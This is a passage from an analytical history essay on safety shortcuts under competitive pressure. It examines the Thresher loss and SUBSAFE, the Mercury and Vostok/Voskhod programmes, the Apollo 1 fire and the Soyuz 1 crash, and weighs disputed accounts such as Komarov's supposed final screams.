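The *Thresher* is strong evidence that the leader in a race cannot be relied on to take care. The United States was ahead in submarines and still sent a boat to its test depth with thousands of joints untested. Its officials knew nothing about K-19's missing backup, so they were not copying Soviet standards. Rivalry contributed indirectly, because the urgency of Polaris drew workers away from the *Thresher*. But the yard stopped testing because the overhaul was late, the fleet was impatient and the yard's managers trusted the joints.

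Even strict safety rules had drawbacks. The chief of naval personnel complained that Rickover rejected so many experienced diesel-submarine officers that the navy ran short of senior people for its nuclear boats. Rickover replied that he needed officers who could adapt to a new technology. His standards may have made the reactor safer but left the rest of the boat with a less experienced crew.

### SUBSAFE

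The navy limited how deep its submarines could dive, and on 3 June 1963 the Bureau of Ships set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The programme covers everything that keeps seawater out and everything a crew needs to recover from flooding, but not fires, weapons or reactors, which have their own rules.

Shipyards had to weld critical pipes and X-ray the joints, or test the joints ultrasonically if they were brazed. They also fitted valves that the crew could close remotely and a simpler, much faster system for blowing the ballast tanks in an emergency. The yard must keep records that trace each critical part from the manufacturer to its place in the boat. If the records are missing, the navy treats the part as unproven, even if it looks sound. This rule directly addresses the failure of December 1962, when the yard stopped testing and the bureau did not know.

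At first, a submarine without a certificate could still sail, but it could not return to its full test depth. Today a new submarine needs certification before its sea trials. Three offices share control. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the requirements and must approve any exception, and a safety office checks the evidence. The programme manager cannot overrule the other two. Certificates also expire, so submarines must be recertified.

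The US Navy lost 16 submarines to noncombat causes between 1915 and 1963, and it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea since. Better technology and training probably helped too. Yurso doubts the navy would have made these changes if the *Thresher* had survived its emergency, and the weak response to the *Barbel* and *Snook* leaks suggests he is right.

### USS Scorpion

The attack submarine *Scorpion*, which lacked full SUBSAFE certification, sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. SUBSAFE work kept submarines in the shipyard much longer, while the navy wanted them at sea to track a growing Soviet fleet. The navy therefore shortened the *Scorpion*'s 1967 overhaul and postponed some of the work, including that on its emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks. It kept a limit on the boat's depth in the meantime.

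Nobody has established what sank the *Scorpion*, so its loss cannot be confidently blamed on the delay. A naval court of inquiry could not determine the cause, and investigators have since argued for an accident with one of the boat's own torpedoes, an explosion in its battery, or flooding. Ølgaard concludes that the reactor was not to blame. The postponed work might have saved the crew if the sinking began with a leak, but it could have done little about a torpedo exploding inside the hull.

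## The first crewed spaceflights, 1957–1965

The United States led in submarines but started behind in spaceflight, so its space programme is a good test of whether the haste at Mayak and Tyuratam came from being behind or from the way the Soviet Union ran its projects.

### Vanguard

According to NASA, the American government accelerated both of its satellite programmes after Sputnik, the Navy's Vanguard and a rival Army project. The Vanguard team had been testing its rocket in steps, with three successful flights so far, and the next, Test Vehicle 3 (TV-3), would be the first with all three stages. Drew Ex Machina's *Vanguard 1 the little satellite that could* (2018) says the team wanted to check the rocket's performance and saw only a remote chance of reaching orbit, but the press presented the flight as America's answer to Sputnik. Motherboard's *Watch the spectacular inferno of America's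 first satellite attempt* (2015) reports that the Eisenhower administration chose to put a satellite on the first complete Vanguard because of the Sputniks, and cites a 1957 magazine article that gave the original launch date as spring 1958.

On 6 December 1957 TV-3 rose about four feet, lost thrust, fell back onto the pad and exploded. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik".

Haste probably did not cause the Vanguard explosion. New rockets often fail on their first full flight, and a satellite weighing about 1.4 kg cannot have made the engine lose thrust. If the launch really had been moved up by several months, the team may have lost time for checks, but none of these accounts links the failure to a skipped check. By hurrying, the government did lose the chance to have an early failure out of public view. According to Drew Ex Machina's separate history of the launch, world attention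 was the last thing the Vanguard team wanted. The Army launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, after the general in charge had dodged reporters' questions about the schedule.

### Ham's flight and the extra test

NASA planned to send astronauts in Project Mercury, its first crewed programme, on short suborbital flights before sending any into orbit. The Space Task Group, under Robert Gilruth, was responsible for the capsule and the astronauts. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, supplied the Redstone rocket for the suborbital flights.

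On 31 January 1961 a Redstone carried a chimpanzee named Ham. A faulty valve made the engine run too hard, and it used up its liquid oxygen early. The abort system detected the drop in engine pressure and fired the capsule's escape rocket, which added still more speed. *MR-2*, the account of the flight in NASA's history of Project Mercury, gives these figures:

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
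| Top speed | 7,100 km/h | 9,400 km/h |
| Greatest height | 185 km | 253 km |
| Distance | 467 km | 679 km |
| Peak load on re-entry | about 12 g | 14.7 g |

A second valve shook open, and the cabin lost most of its air. Ham's separately pressurised couch protected him. When the capsule hit the sea, the heat shield knocked two holes in it, and by the time a helicopter picked it up more than two and a half hours later, it held about 360 kg of water. Ham came out in good condition.

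Gilruth's group was encouraged because Ham had survived a series of faults. Its engineers were satisfied with the quick repairs Marshall had tested on the ground, and the astronauts were impatient to fly. Von Braun's team was less satisfied because the previous Redstone had also accelerated too much. Kurt Debus, who ran the team's launches, wanted at least one uncrewed flight without a major fault before anyone rode the rocket.

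The two groups met on 13 February to decide whether the next Redstone should carry a man. Marshall brought a list of 18 weak spots, seven of them major component problems. It estimated an 88% chance of a successful launch and a 98% chance that the astronaut would survive. Its engineers doubted that the faults on the last two flights would have endangered a passenger. Von Braun nevertheless insisted on another test. He reminded Gilruth's group of its own rule that nobody would fly until every responsible party was satisfied, though he told his press chief that same month that a 100% assurance of safe return did not exist. By the end of February seven changes to the rocket still seemed to need a flight test, and NASA headquarters agreed to add one.

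The race seemed less urgent when NASA decided to add an uncrewed Redstone test. The Soviet Union had announced three flights of its prototype crewed spacecraft, and two of them had failed. Then on 9 March a Soviet dog returned safely from orbit, and NASA's managers could see that the extra test might let the Soviet Union put a person in space first. They kept the test in the schedule, and the Redstone flew on 24 March and came down within 8 km of its target.

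Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. NASA's administrator, James Webb, went on television that morning and promised that nobody would rush the Mercury program into flying early. Alan Shepard made the first American spaceflight on 5 May.

NASA did hurry one test after Gagarin's flight. Within days, its managers changed the plan for an uncrewed launch of the larger Atlas rocket from a long arc over the Atlantic to a full orbit. They had no time to revise most of the paperwork, and programmers were still checking the new flight plan the day before the launch. On 25 April the Atlas, carrying a machine that simulated an astronaut's breathing, failed to turn towards the horizon, and the range safety officer blew it up after 40 seconds. The fault was in the autopilot and had no obvious connection with the change of plan.

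### Did the test cost the United States the race?

NASA's *Mercury-Redstone Launch Vehicle* calls the March flight a complete success but says the resulting delay let Gagarin go first. AmericaSpace's *‘We Had ‘Em By the Short Hairs’* (2016) also describes a race that the United States lost. If Shepard had ridden the March rocket, he would have beaten Gagarin by 19 days.

But Shepard's capsule was not ready in March. It had reached Cape Canaveral in December 1960 and needed 21 weeks of work there. According to *Suborbital Flights into Space*, a chapter of the same NASA history, checks and repairs to the control thrusters had pushed the launch back to 6 March, corroded pipes added another eight days, and further defects meant that the capsule could not have flown before 2 May. The March test used an old dummy capsule. Siddiqi puts the crewed flight's earlier date at 25 April, which would also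 have been too late for Shepard to be first. Still, the capsule team may have had less reason to rush once the rocket was delayed, so nobody can be sure that Shepard would have lost anyway. Von Braun and Gilruth could not have been sure of it in February either, and they accepted the risk of coming second.

NASA was also risking a smaller prize than the one Gagarin won, because a Redstone could carry a capsule into space but not into orbit. Shepard's flight lasted 15 minutes, with about five minutes of weightlessness, while Gagarin flew for 108 minutes at more than three times the speed. No American reached orbit until February 1962. By adding the test, NASA gave up a chance to put the first human in space, but it had no chance at the first crewed orbit anyway. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, though putting a man in space before Gagarin would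 still have been a triumph.

Publicity also gave NASA a reason to be careful. About 45 million Americans watched Shepard's launch on television, and some senators had wanted NASA to postpone it and then fly in secret, in case it failed. NASA would have faced the full consequences of killing an astronaut in front of that audience. Some of the president's scientific advisers also had medical doubts about putting a man in space, and *Suborbital Flights into Space* concludes that NASA could not have gone ahead so soon if Gagarin had not already come back healthy. In this respect, the Soviet success made it easier for NASA to accept the risk.

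### What the Soviet Union required before Gagarin flew

In September 1960 the heads of the Soviet defence industry, with Korolev and other chief designers, proposed a crewed flight for that December, in time to beat Mercury. The R-16 explosion delayed the work, and two flights carrying dogs then failed. The first spacecraft launched on 1 December. The next day its braking engine fired too briefly, which would have brought it down outside Soviet territory, and an explosive charge fitted to keep it out of foreign hands destroyed it with both dogs aboard. On 22 December the second rocket's third stage shut down early. The capsule landed in Siberia, where rescuers found the dogs alive after their ejection seat had jammed.

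In January 1961 the State Commission decided that a man could fly only after two successful automated flights of the same version of the spacecraft. It allowed the first of these flights before engineers had finished ground tests, but required them to complete the tests before the second. Siddiqi takes the decision on the first flight as evidence that Korolev's bureau was trying to get ahead of NASA. The two spacecraft flew on 9 and 25 March, each carrying a dog and a mannequin, and both returned safely.

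Korolev then suggested launching a cosmonaut in late April, for the May Day celebrations. Khrushchev told him to launch earlier or later, probably because he feared a disaster on a national holiday. Five months earlier, Marshal Nedelin had died trying to launch the R-16 in time for another holiday.

The commission had insisted on real tests, but safety margins were still thin. This combination of rocket and upper stage had failed on eight of its 16 launches. That record is not strictly comparable with Marshall's reliability estimate for the Redstone, because it includes early failures that engineers had since corrected, and because Gagarin had an ejection seat. Even so, von Braun had held back the Redstone when his own staff rated it 88% reliable.

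The backup for the braking engine was also weaker than it looked. If the engine failed, traces of air at the planned height would slow the spacecraft and bring it down in two to seven days, and Gagarin carried food and water for ten. But the unit that dried the cabin air had leaked in long tests. The commission accepted it because the planned flight would last less than two hours, even though Gagarin would need it if he were stranded in orbit for days. The rocket then carried him about 70 km higher than planned, where the wait could have been longer.

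The braking engine worked, but afterwards the capsule and the equipment section behind it stayed loosely connected by cables and tumbled together for about ten minutes. The two parts had also failed to separate properly on the flight of 22 December. Siddiqi does not think Gagarin's life was in danger.

Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, had died of burns three weeks earlier, on 23 March. He was spending 15 days alone in a test chamber with oxygen-rich air when he threw a piece of alcohol-soaked cotton onto a hotplate and started a fire. The second automated spacecraft flew two days after his death, as planned. The Soviet government did not disclose the death until 1986.

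### Voskhod 1

By the end of 1963, six people had flown in Vostok, the one-seat spacecraft that carried Gagarin, and NASA was preparing a two-seat craft called Gemini. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership* dates the first uncrewed Gemini test to April 1964. The next Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, was far from ready. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a plan emerged in early 1964 to modify Vostok quickly for the first flight with a crew of several people and the first spacewalk. The modified craft was called Voskhod.

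To fit three men into the Vostok cabin, the designers had to remove equipment. Zak explains in *From Vostok to Voskhod* that weight and space were so limited that the crew had to fly without pressure suits. The designers also removed the ejection seats. On Gagarin's flight, Korolev and two colleagues had a password for ejecting him during the first 40 seconds after launch, but a Voskhod crew had no usable escape if the rocket failed in that period. The designers did add a second parachute, and small rockets to soften the landing, which the crew would now make inside the capsule.

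General Nikolai Kamanin, who supervised the cosmonauts, had two or three months to prepare the crew and complained that the flight was a dangerous adventure. One uncrewed Voskhod flew on 6 October 1964. Six days later Vladimir Komarov, Konstantin Feoktistov and Boris Yegorov flew for a day and returned unhurt. Feoktistov had helped design the spacecraft, so at least one crew member understood the risk.

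The best-known explanation for Voskhod's three-person crew is that Khrushchev demanded it. RussianSpaceWeb's *Voskhod*, apparently drawing on Chertok's memoirs, relates that he telephoned Korolev to demand a crew of three after learning that Gemini would carry two people and the later Apollo three. Korolev reportedly called this "absolutely impossible" before agreeing to think about it. The site treats the story as a legend and raises the question of why Khrushchev would have settled on three, rather than four or five, unless Korolev had already told him what might be possible. If Korolev had, he helped shape the order he later had to carry out.

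Gemini was the main reason the Soviets hurried the Voskhod flights. The University of Lynchburg's *Crewed Spacecraft (Part 3)* (2020) describes both flights as attempts to get ahead of it, and the dates fit: Voskhod 1 flew five months before the first crewed Gemini, and Voskhod 2 flew five days before it. According to Siddiqi's account of the earlier flights, the celebrations after Sputnik had committed the Soviet government to an image of technical superiority, and it felt obliged to keep producing firsts. Khrushchev's personal wishes cannot be the whole explanation, because his colleagues removed him from power just after Voskhod 1 landed and the second flight still went ahead.

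### Voskhod 2

In December 1964 senior officials sent the Party's Central Committee a schedule for the spacewalk. RussianSpaceWeb reports that they planned to test every system on an uncrewed flight with a mannequin, then fly a crew of two by the end of March.

The uncrewed craft reached orbit in February 1965, and its airlock and spacesuit inflated normally. Ground controllers then mistakenly sent two commands at once instead of one after the other, and the combined signal set off the self-destruct charge. The airlock was not at fault, but the spacecraft was destroyed long before it could attempt a landing. Less than four weeks later, on 18 March, Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov took off.

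Leonov became the first person to leave a spacecraft in orbit, and nearly failed to get back in. In Air & Space Magazine's *The Nightmare of Voskhod 2*, he recalls struggling into the airlock and then curling his body round in the narrow tube to close the hatch. Soviet television and radio cut their live broadcast without explanation and played Mozart's *Requiem*. The automatic landing system later failed, so Belyayev steered the spacecraft down by hand, landing in a remote forest.

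A second uncrewed flight might have exposed the landing fault. It probably would not have revealed Leonov's difficulty getting back into the airlock, because a mannequin could not have attempted it.

### Position or system?

These flights go against the claim that laggards are careless. The United States added a test in 1961 while it was trailing, and the Soviet Union gave up suits and ejection seats in 1964 while it was leading. One could reply that the Soviet Union was already behind by 1964, because Gemini would be able to change its orbit and meet another spacecraft, and Voskhod could do neither. Korolev's engineers knew how limited Voskhod was. When an American official called it the prototype of a "space cruiser", Chertok wrote, as RussianSpaceWeb quotes him, "We wished it was true." But the Soviet Union still held nearly every record. If a country in that position counts as trailing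 whenever its rival has something better on the way, almost any side that cuts safety will count as a laggard, and almost no evidence could count against the claim.

A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union, then the leader, cut its safety margins to protect a lead it expected to lose. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this when each side can see the other's capability, and Gemini's schedule was public. The same model fits NASA's behavior in 1961 poorly, when the race was very close and the Americans became more careful.

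The Soviet system cannot explain the whole difference either, because Korolev had to complete two clean flights of much the same spacecraft before Gagarin could fly. In 1961 he could wait for those flights and still hope to be first. Waiting would not have helped in 1964, because a Vostok cabin had no room for three people in pressure suits, and keeping the suits meant flying a smaller crew. The two countries also differed in who could stop a launch. Von Braun's centre was responsible for the rocket and could delay the flight until it was satisfied, whereas Kamanin objected to Voskhod 1 but had no power to stop it.

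The United States did not copy Voskhod's lower safety standards. Gemini crews still launched in pressure suits and ejection seats. Webb took Voskhod 1 as a sign that the Soviet Union was continuing a large programme, and Soviet secrecy hid how the designers had fitted three men into the capsule. By mid-1965 Korolev was worried. In a letter that NASA published in its history of the Soviet programme, he asked for urgent measures to keep the Soviet lead, especially in the flights to the Moon that both countries were preparing.

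### Why nobody died

The Voskhod 1 crew would have needed pressure suits only if the cabin leaked, and ejection seats only if the rocket failed early in its climb. Neither happened, so the flight showed that the cabin and rocket could work, but not that it was safe to fly without suits and ejection seats. On Voskhod 2, Leonov and Belyayev survived through their own skill after their equipment failed.

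Two successful flights are very little evidence of how dangerous Voskhod was. If each flight had had a 20% chance of killing its crew, there would still have been a 64% chance of both crews returning safely. But the safe returns made it easier for Soviet managers to trust their methods when they launched the first crewed Soyuz in 1967.

Soyuz crews later also flew without pressure suits, which DavidDarling.info's *Voskhod* calls a similar gamble. In June 1971 a valve opened on Soyuz 11 during its return to Earth, the cabin lost its air, and all three cosmonauts died.

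## Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1, 1967

In 1965 and 1966 the United States flew ten crewed Gemini missions, on which astronauts practised changing orbit, docking and working outside the spacecraft. The Soviet Union flew nobody in those years after Voskhod 2 in March 1965, so the United States took the lead in crewed spaceflight. Early in 1967 each country had a fatal accident with the new spacecraft its Moon plans depended on. Three American astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire on the launch pad on 27 January, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1 crashed on 24 April.

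### Apollo's deadline

President Kennedy promised in 1961, weeks after Gagarin's flight, to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By 1967 the United States was ahead, but NASA was still working to the deadline the country had set when it was behind.

By late 1965 the Apollo spacecraft was behind schedule. Major General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, took a team for two weeks to its builder, North American Aviation, which also made the second stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, to find out why. In the *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965), he told the company that its first spacecraft meant for a crew had slipped by more than a year, that its workmanship was poor, and that NASA's inspectors kept finding defects its own had missed. His team also feared that delayed and compromised ground tests would leave NASA without fully tested spacecraft for the Moon landing.

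Phillips's superior, George Mueller, wrote to the company's president that he had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met". He said that, because of the delays, NASA had already postponed several flights, left some systems out of an early test spacecraft and dropped seven test and flight spacecraft from the programme. The last two steps reduced a safety margin by leaving fewer chances to find faults before a crew flew.

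Both men were worried about the schedule and the budget, and neither mentions the Soviet Union in his letter. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records Mueller's argument that a slower programme would cost more, because NASA would have to pay its workforce for longer.

The review shows that the programme's managers knew about the bad workmanship more than a year before the fire. They asked the company for better management and a smaller workforce but did not offer it more time. The review did not warn of a fire, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that it had little direct bearing on the accident, though it later helped to show that NASA had kept Congress poorly informed. Even James Webb, who ran NASA, apparently did not know the review existed.

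### The fire

On 27 January Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee climbed into their spacecraft at Cape Kennedy to rehearse the countdown for a flight on 21 February. The rocket held no fuel, and NASA did not class the test as hazardous. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, the launch centre therefore did not apply its normal procedures for hazardous tests.

In space, an Apollo cabin would hold pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure. This was enough to breathe and required lighter, simpler equipment than a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. On the ground, engineers filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above outside air pressure. Each litre then held more than five times as much oxygen as a litre of ordinary air. The cabin contained many materials that only smoulder in air but burn fiercely under those conditions.

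The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure in the cabin held it shut. Even before the fire, the pressure difference pushed on the hatch with about 1.4 tonnes of force per square metre. The fire then raised the pressure until the cabin burst. Scientific American's *Apollo 1* reports that flames filled the spacecraft in ten seconds and that all three men died in less than a minute.

The investigating board published its conclusions that April. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives an electrical arc near the cabin floor as the most probable cause of the fire, but the board never identified the source for certain. Scientific American's claim that the board traced the fire to one particular wire goes beyond the evidence.

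The board also found many signs of a hurried programme. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to be made, and engineers ordered 623 more after delivery. Nobody had tested a complete spacecraft for vibration. NASA issued a 209-page revision of the test procedure the evening before the fatal test, though the board concluded that this did not contribute to the accident. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by during the test.

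### What would have saved the crew

Filling the Apollo 1 cabin with ordinary air instead of pure oxygen would have helped most, because a spark would probably have started a much slower fire, or none. A hatch that opened outwards within seconds might also have given the crew a chance to escape. A rescue team alone would have done little good, because nobody could open the hatch until the cabin burst, and the crew lost consciousness soon afterwards.

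Haste may well have made a spark more likely, since the board found defects in the design, manufacture and inspection of the wiring. But haste is a poor explanation for the pure oxygen, because NASA had already used it in Mercury and Gemini, and filling the cabin with air for the rehearsal would probably have taken little time. The Senate's space committee concluded that years of success with pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency". The *Thresher*'s officers had trusted its pipe joints for much the same reason.

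NASA had also received advice to be more careful. RealClearHistory's *Soviet Fire That Might've Saved Apollo 1* (2017) reports that North American recommended against running tests with the spacecraft at high pressure. The contractor whose work Phillips had criticised was therefore more cautious than NASA on this point. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* quotes an editorial that predicted the first such death would probably happen on the ground and called for recommended safety practices.

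### Would news of Bondarenko's death have helped?

The Soviet Union had known how quickly an oxygen fire could kill since March 1961, when one in a test chamber fatally burned the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko. Moon Hoax Debunked's *14.4 Valentin Bondarenko* (2017) reports that the door took half an hour to open and that he died in hospital 16 hours later with burns everywhere except his feet. Oberg (1988), in *Uncovering Soviet Disasters*, cites the defence minister's top-secret order, signed four days after Gagarin's flight, to provide for Bondarenko's family.

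When the story came out in 1986, some people wondered whether knowing it earlier could have prevented the Apollo fire. In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles describes two changes NASA might have made had it known. It could have added nitrogen to the cabin, or at least given up the leak check that required raising the cabin pressure above normal air pressure.

But NASA already had plenty of evidence that pure oxygen was dangerous. Some American specialists had objected to it as early as 1959, and in 1962 fires broke out in two oxygen chambers, one Air Force and one Navy. Everyone survived those fires, so a death might have made a stronger impression, but managers could have dismissed Bondarenko's accident as carelessness with a hotplate, which a spacecraft would not carry.

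Disclosure of Bondarenko's accident probably would not have changed NASA's decision to use pure oxygen, since the agency had known the arguments against it for years. It might have led someone to ask how quickly a crew could get out, because the closest similarity between the two accidents was a door that took too long to open.

### Three failed Soyuz flights

The Soviet Union learned of the Apollo fire from the news. Outside analysts expected it to delay the American programme by at least a year. NASA's history of the Soviet programme says the fire must have given Soviet managers some hope of catching up. On 9 March General Kamanin, who supervised the cosmonauts, told Warsaw Radio that his country was not tied to a date. He blamed the American deaths on unnecessary haste.

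The Soviets were hurrying too. Sergei Korolev had died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin now led the design bureau. Its new spacecraft, Soyuz, was years late. Engineers had expected to check the first flight model in 30 days, but they found 2,123 defects and took four months. A deputy minister held meetings at the factory every morning and approved bonuses for people who sped up the work. The hatch turned out to be too narrow for a cosmonaut wearing a spacesuit and backpack. Mishin refused to widen it on the first few spacecraft because that would have taken months, so the designers moved the backpack to the waist.

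The bureau then tried to launch Soyuz three times without a crew.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 November 1966 | The spacecraft lost most of the fuel for its main steering thrusters within 15 minutes. It came down off course, and its self-destruct charge blew up the capsule. |
| 14 December 1966 | The engines shut down on the pad. The escape rocket fired 27 minutes later and set the launcher alight. The explosion killed an officer and destroyed the pad. |
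| 7 February 1967 | The star sensor failed and the main steering system ran out of fuel. The capsule landed on the frozen Aral Sea with a hole in its base and sank. |

On the third flight, a 30 by 10 mm hole let the air out of the spacecraft. A crew would have died, because Soyuz crews, like the Voskhod 1 crew, were to fly without pressure suits.

### The debate over a fourth test

In February and March the bureau discussed whether to fly another uncrewed test or go straight to a crewed mission. The ambitious plan for the crewed mission called for Komarov to take off alone in Soyuz 1 and three more cosmonauts to follow in Soyuz 2 the next day. The spacecraft would dock, and two of the Soyuz 2 cosmonauts would cross to Soyuz 1 on a spacewalk.

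Most of the designers favoured flying a crew, which Siddiqi calls remarkable in The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. Their argument was that a cosmonaut could steer the spacecraft by hand if the automatic systems failed, as members of the State Commission thought one could have done on both flights that reached orbit. Komarov's flight would show that they were partly right, but a pilot could do nothing about a hole in the base of the capsule or a parachute that did not open.

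Ivan Prudnikov, a senior designer, objected that the improved heat shield had not been tested enough. General Aleksandr Mrykin, a senior official at the main space research institute, and General Anatoly Kirillov, a deputy chief of the launch site, also opposed the launch at some stage. Majority votes overruled all three.

On 25 March the Military-Industrial Commission asked whether the equipment would work. Kamanin expressed full confidence and said of the repaired base, "We believe Mishin." On 14 April technical managers told the State Commission about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, according to The Space Review. The State Commission decided that day to start fuelling. Three weeks after the March meeting, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident but saw no strong enough reason to object.

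### Komarov's flight

Komarov took off before dawn on 23 April. One of his two solar panels failed to open, so the spacecraft had about half the electrical current it needed. A fogged sensor could no longer find the Sun and stars. A backup system used the charged particles around the spacecraft to work out its direction, but exhaust from the thrusters made this unreliable.

One precaution did work. The day before, the chief designers had told both crews that a failure of the docking radar or a low charge from the solar panels on Soyuz 1 would stop the second launch. The charge was low, so the State Commission cancelled Soyuz 2. Two of its cosmonauts complained of "excessive caution", though the decision may have saved their lives.

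Controllers told Komarov to land on his 17th orbit. The automatic system lost its orientation in the Earth's shadow and correctly did not fire the engine. Recordings of Komarov's radio conversations show that he then tried an untested manual method, which also failed. Historians had long believed that the next attempt after the 17th orbit was the one on the 19th.

On the 19th orbit, Komarov followed a procedure that no cosmonaut had trained for. He lined up the spacecraft by eye in daylight, held it steady with gyroscopes across the night side of the Earth, checked its alignment again after sunrise and fired the engine for 146 seconds. The capsule then entered the atmosphere on a survivable course, but its parachutes did not open. Komarov died when it hit the ground, and the wreckage burned.

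### The screams and the 203 faults

A more dramatic, widely repeated story comes mainly from the 2011 edition of *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. As IFLScience's *The man who fell from space* retells it, Gagarin and senior technicians found 203 structural faults in the spacecraft months before launch and listed them in a ten-page memo, but nobody dared to take it to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Komarov supposedly knew that he would die, spoke by video link to the weeping premier, Alexei Kosygin, and cursed his superiors as he fell.

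Wolchover (2011) reports in *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* that the new claims rest on one former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, whose story nobody had verified. Siddiqi says in Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* that Kosygin never spoke to Komarov and had nothing to do with the mission.

Siddiqi later used the full recordings from the main control station, which the historian Slava Gerovitch had transcribed. Komarov sounded anxious at times about the failing equipment but was calm before re-entry. In his last clear exchange, quoted in The Space Review, he said, "I feel excellent, everything is in order."

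Nobody could have heard Komarov scream after that, because his main antennas were in the lines of parachutes that never opened properly and no receiver was within range of his only other antenna. The recordings do not cover every remote tracking station. A Soviet tracking official recalled a German tape on which Komarov seemed to say he was dying, but Siddiqi finds that account full of inconsistencies.

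No known document supports the figure of 203 faults. The documented figure is the 101 or more anomalies of 14 April, which engineers reported openly to the body that approved the flight. This matters for the question of blame because the managers went ahead knowing about a long list of problems.

Komarov may not have been a reluctant victim. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* cites notes by Mishin in which Komarov presses for crewed flights as soon as possible. The older story of his reluctance persists, and Astronomy's *April 23, 1967* still referred readers to *Starman* in April 2026.

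### Why the parachutes failed

A Soyuz capsule carried its main parachute in a container in its side. About 9.5 km up, the capsule threw off the container's lid and released a small braking parachute. After 17 seconds, the braking parachute was supposed to pull out the main one, which had an area of 1,000 square metres. If the capsule was still falling too fast, a sensor would release a smaller backup.

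On Soyuz 1 the braking parachute opened, but the main parachute stuck in its container. The braking parachute therefore stayed attached, and the backup parachute tangled with it. The capsule hit the ground at about 40 metres per second, roughly the speed the braking parachute was designed to slow it to.

The official inquiry blamed air pressure for the jammed parachute. Once the parachute container's lid came off, its inside was exposed to the thin outside air, while cabin air at sea-level pressure pushed on its walls. The walls bent inwards and gripped the tightly packed parachute. None of the uncrewed missions had revealed this problem. The first capsule blew up before landing, the second never left the ground, and the third had a hole that let its cabin pressure fall. The fault had also not appeared in at least four capsules dropped from aircraft, which the inquiry put down to chance.

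Boris Chertok, one of Mishin's deputies, published another explanation in the 1990s. The factory hardened each capsule's heat-resistant coating in a heated chamber, and the two capsules for the April mission went in before the lids of their parachute containers were ready. Chertok thought resin got into the containers and left their walls rough and sticky. RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident* adds that the capsules used for the drop tests had a foam coating and never went through this process.

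Chertok's version explains the successful drop tests better than chance does. The factory also introduced a rule that workers must remove the containers before heating a capsule, which suggests that someone took the possibility seriously. But Konstantin Feoktistov, a leading Soyuz designer, found no support for it in the production records. He also doubted that both the factory's inspectors and the military's would have missed the error, and some of the factory's workers denied that it happened. In 2000, Siddiqi thought the resin explanation more likely, but he left the question open in 2017. Mishin believed for many years that someone had packed the parachute badly, a theory that the investigators had considered and dropped.

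### Would another test have found the fault?

None of the objectors suspected the parachutes in the spring of 1967, even though two of seven drop tests had failed the previous year. After the backup parachute failed to open in August 1966, Kamanin wrote in his diary that the system was worse than Vostok's.

Whether another uncrewed flight would have revealed the fault depends partly on which explanation is right. If the parachute jammed by chance, one more flight could have landed safely. If it jammed one time in three, for example, four drop tests would have had about a 20% chance of missing the fault, and one more flight a 67% chance. If resin was to blame, any capsule with the same contamination would probably have crashed.

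Mishin might well have used Komarov's spacecraft for the test. After the December explosion he had converted a Soyuz meant for a crew to an uncrewed flight, and Komarov's was among the next available. In that case the parachute would probably have failed with nobody on board.

But without Komarov, the capsule might never have reached that point. He brought it back by steering manually after the automatic system had failed. With no pilot, the spacecraft could have run out of power in orbit or blown itself up, as the first one had. The engineers would then have fixed the solar panel and sensors and learned nothing about the parachute.

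Requiring an uncrewed Soyuz to complete its mission and land properly before any crew could fly would have been much more effective than adding one extra attempt. The State Commission had required two such flights before Gagarin's, but by Siddiqi's account Soyuz had not made one before its first crewed flight.

### Mishin's denial

When an interviewer asked Mishin about political pressure in 1990, he said that officials had always hurried him and his colleagues. But he denied that deadlines had caused mistakes, saying that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain that his own system worked.

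Mishin's argument has some merit. No supervisor is known to have approved a parachute he thought would fail, and more time at the launch site might not have exposed the fault. But Mishin was also defending his own decision and those of his deputies. If Chertok's explanation is correct, late parts at the factory led directly to the accident. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the head of the factory had admitted in December 1966 to mistakes in assembling three Soyuz spacecraft, including the one Komarov flew. Kamanin's diary also shows that someone could have private doubts and still give public approval.

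Pressure better explains why Soyuz 1 carried a cosmonaut. The Space Review lists the two-year gap in Soviet crewed flights, the approaching anniversaries and a system that discouraged dissent. Soviet leaders hoped that the docking would overshadow all ten Gemini flights, so the American lead was a real motive, but the date had more to do with politics at home and in the Soviet bloc. May Day was a week away, and Komarov dedicated his flight to the Revolution's fiftieth anniversary that November. Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Party, reportedly also wanted a launch before Brezhnev met other communist leaders in Czechoslovakia on 24 April. An uncrewed test would have been useless for any of these occasions.

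The pilots had their own reasons for wanting to fly. Kamanin was pleased when the uncrewed Soyuz flights ran into trouble, because this showed that spacecraft needed pilots.

Being behind therefore added to the pressure, but it cannot fully explain why Soyuz 1 flew with a crew before a fully successful uncrewed test. Korolev's bureau had already done the same with Voskhod 2 in 1965, when the Soviet Union still led.

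### How each side recovered

The pauses were surprisingly similar in length.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 27 January 1967 | 24 April 1967 |
| Next uncrewed flight of the spacecraft | November 1967, after 9 months | October 1967, after 6 months |
| Next crewed flight | October 1968, after 20 months | October 1968, after 18 months |
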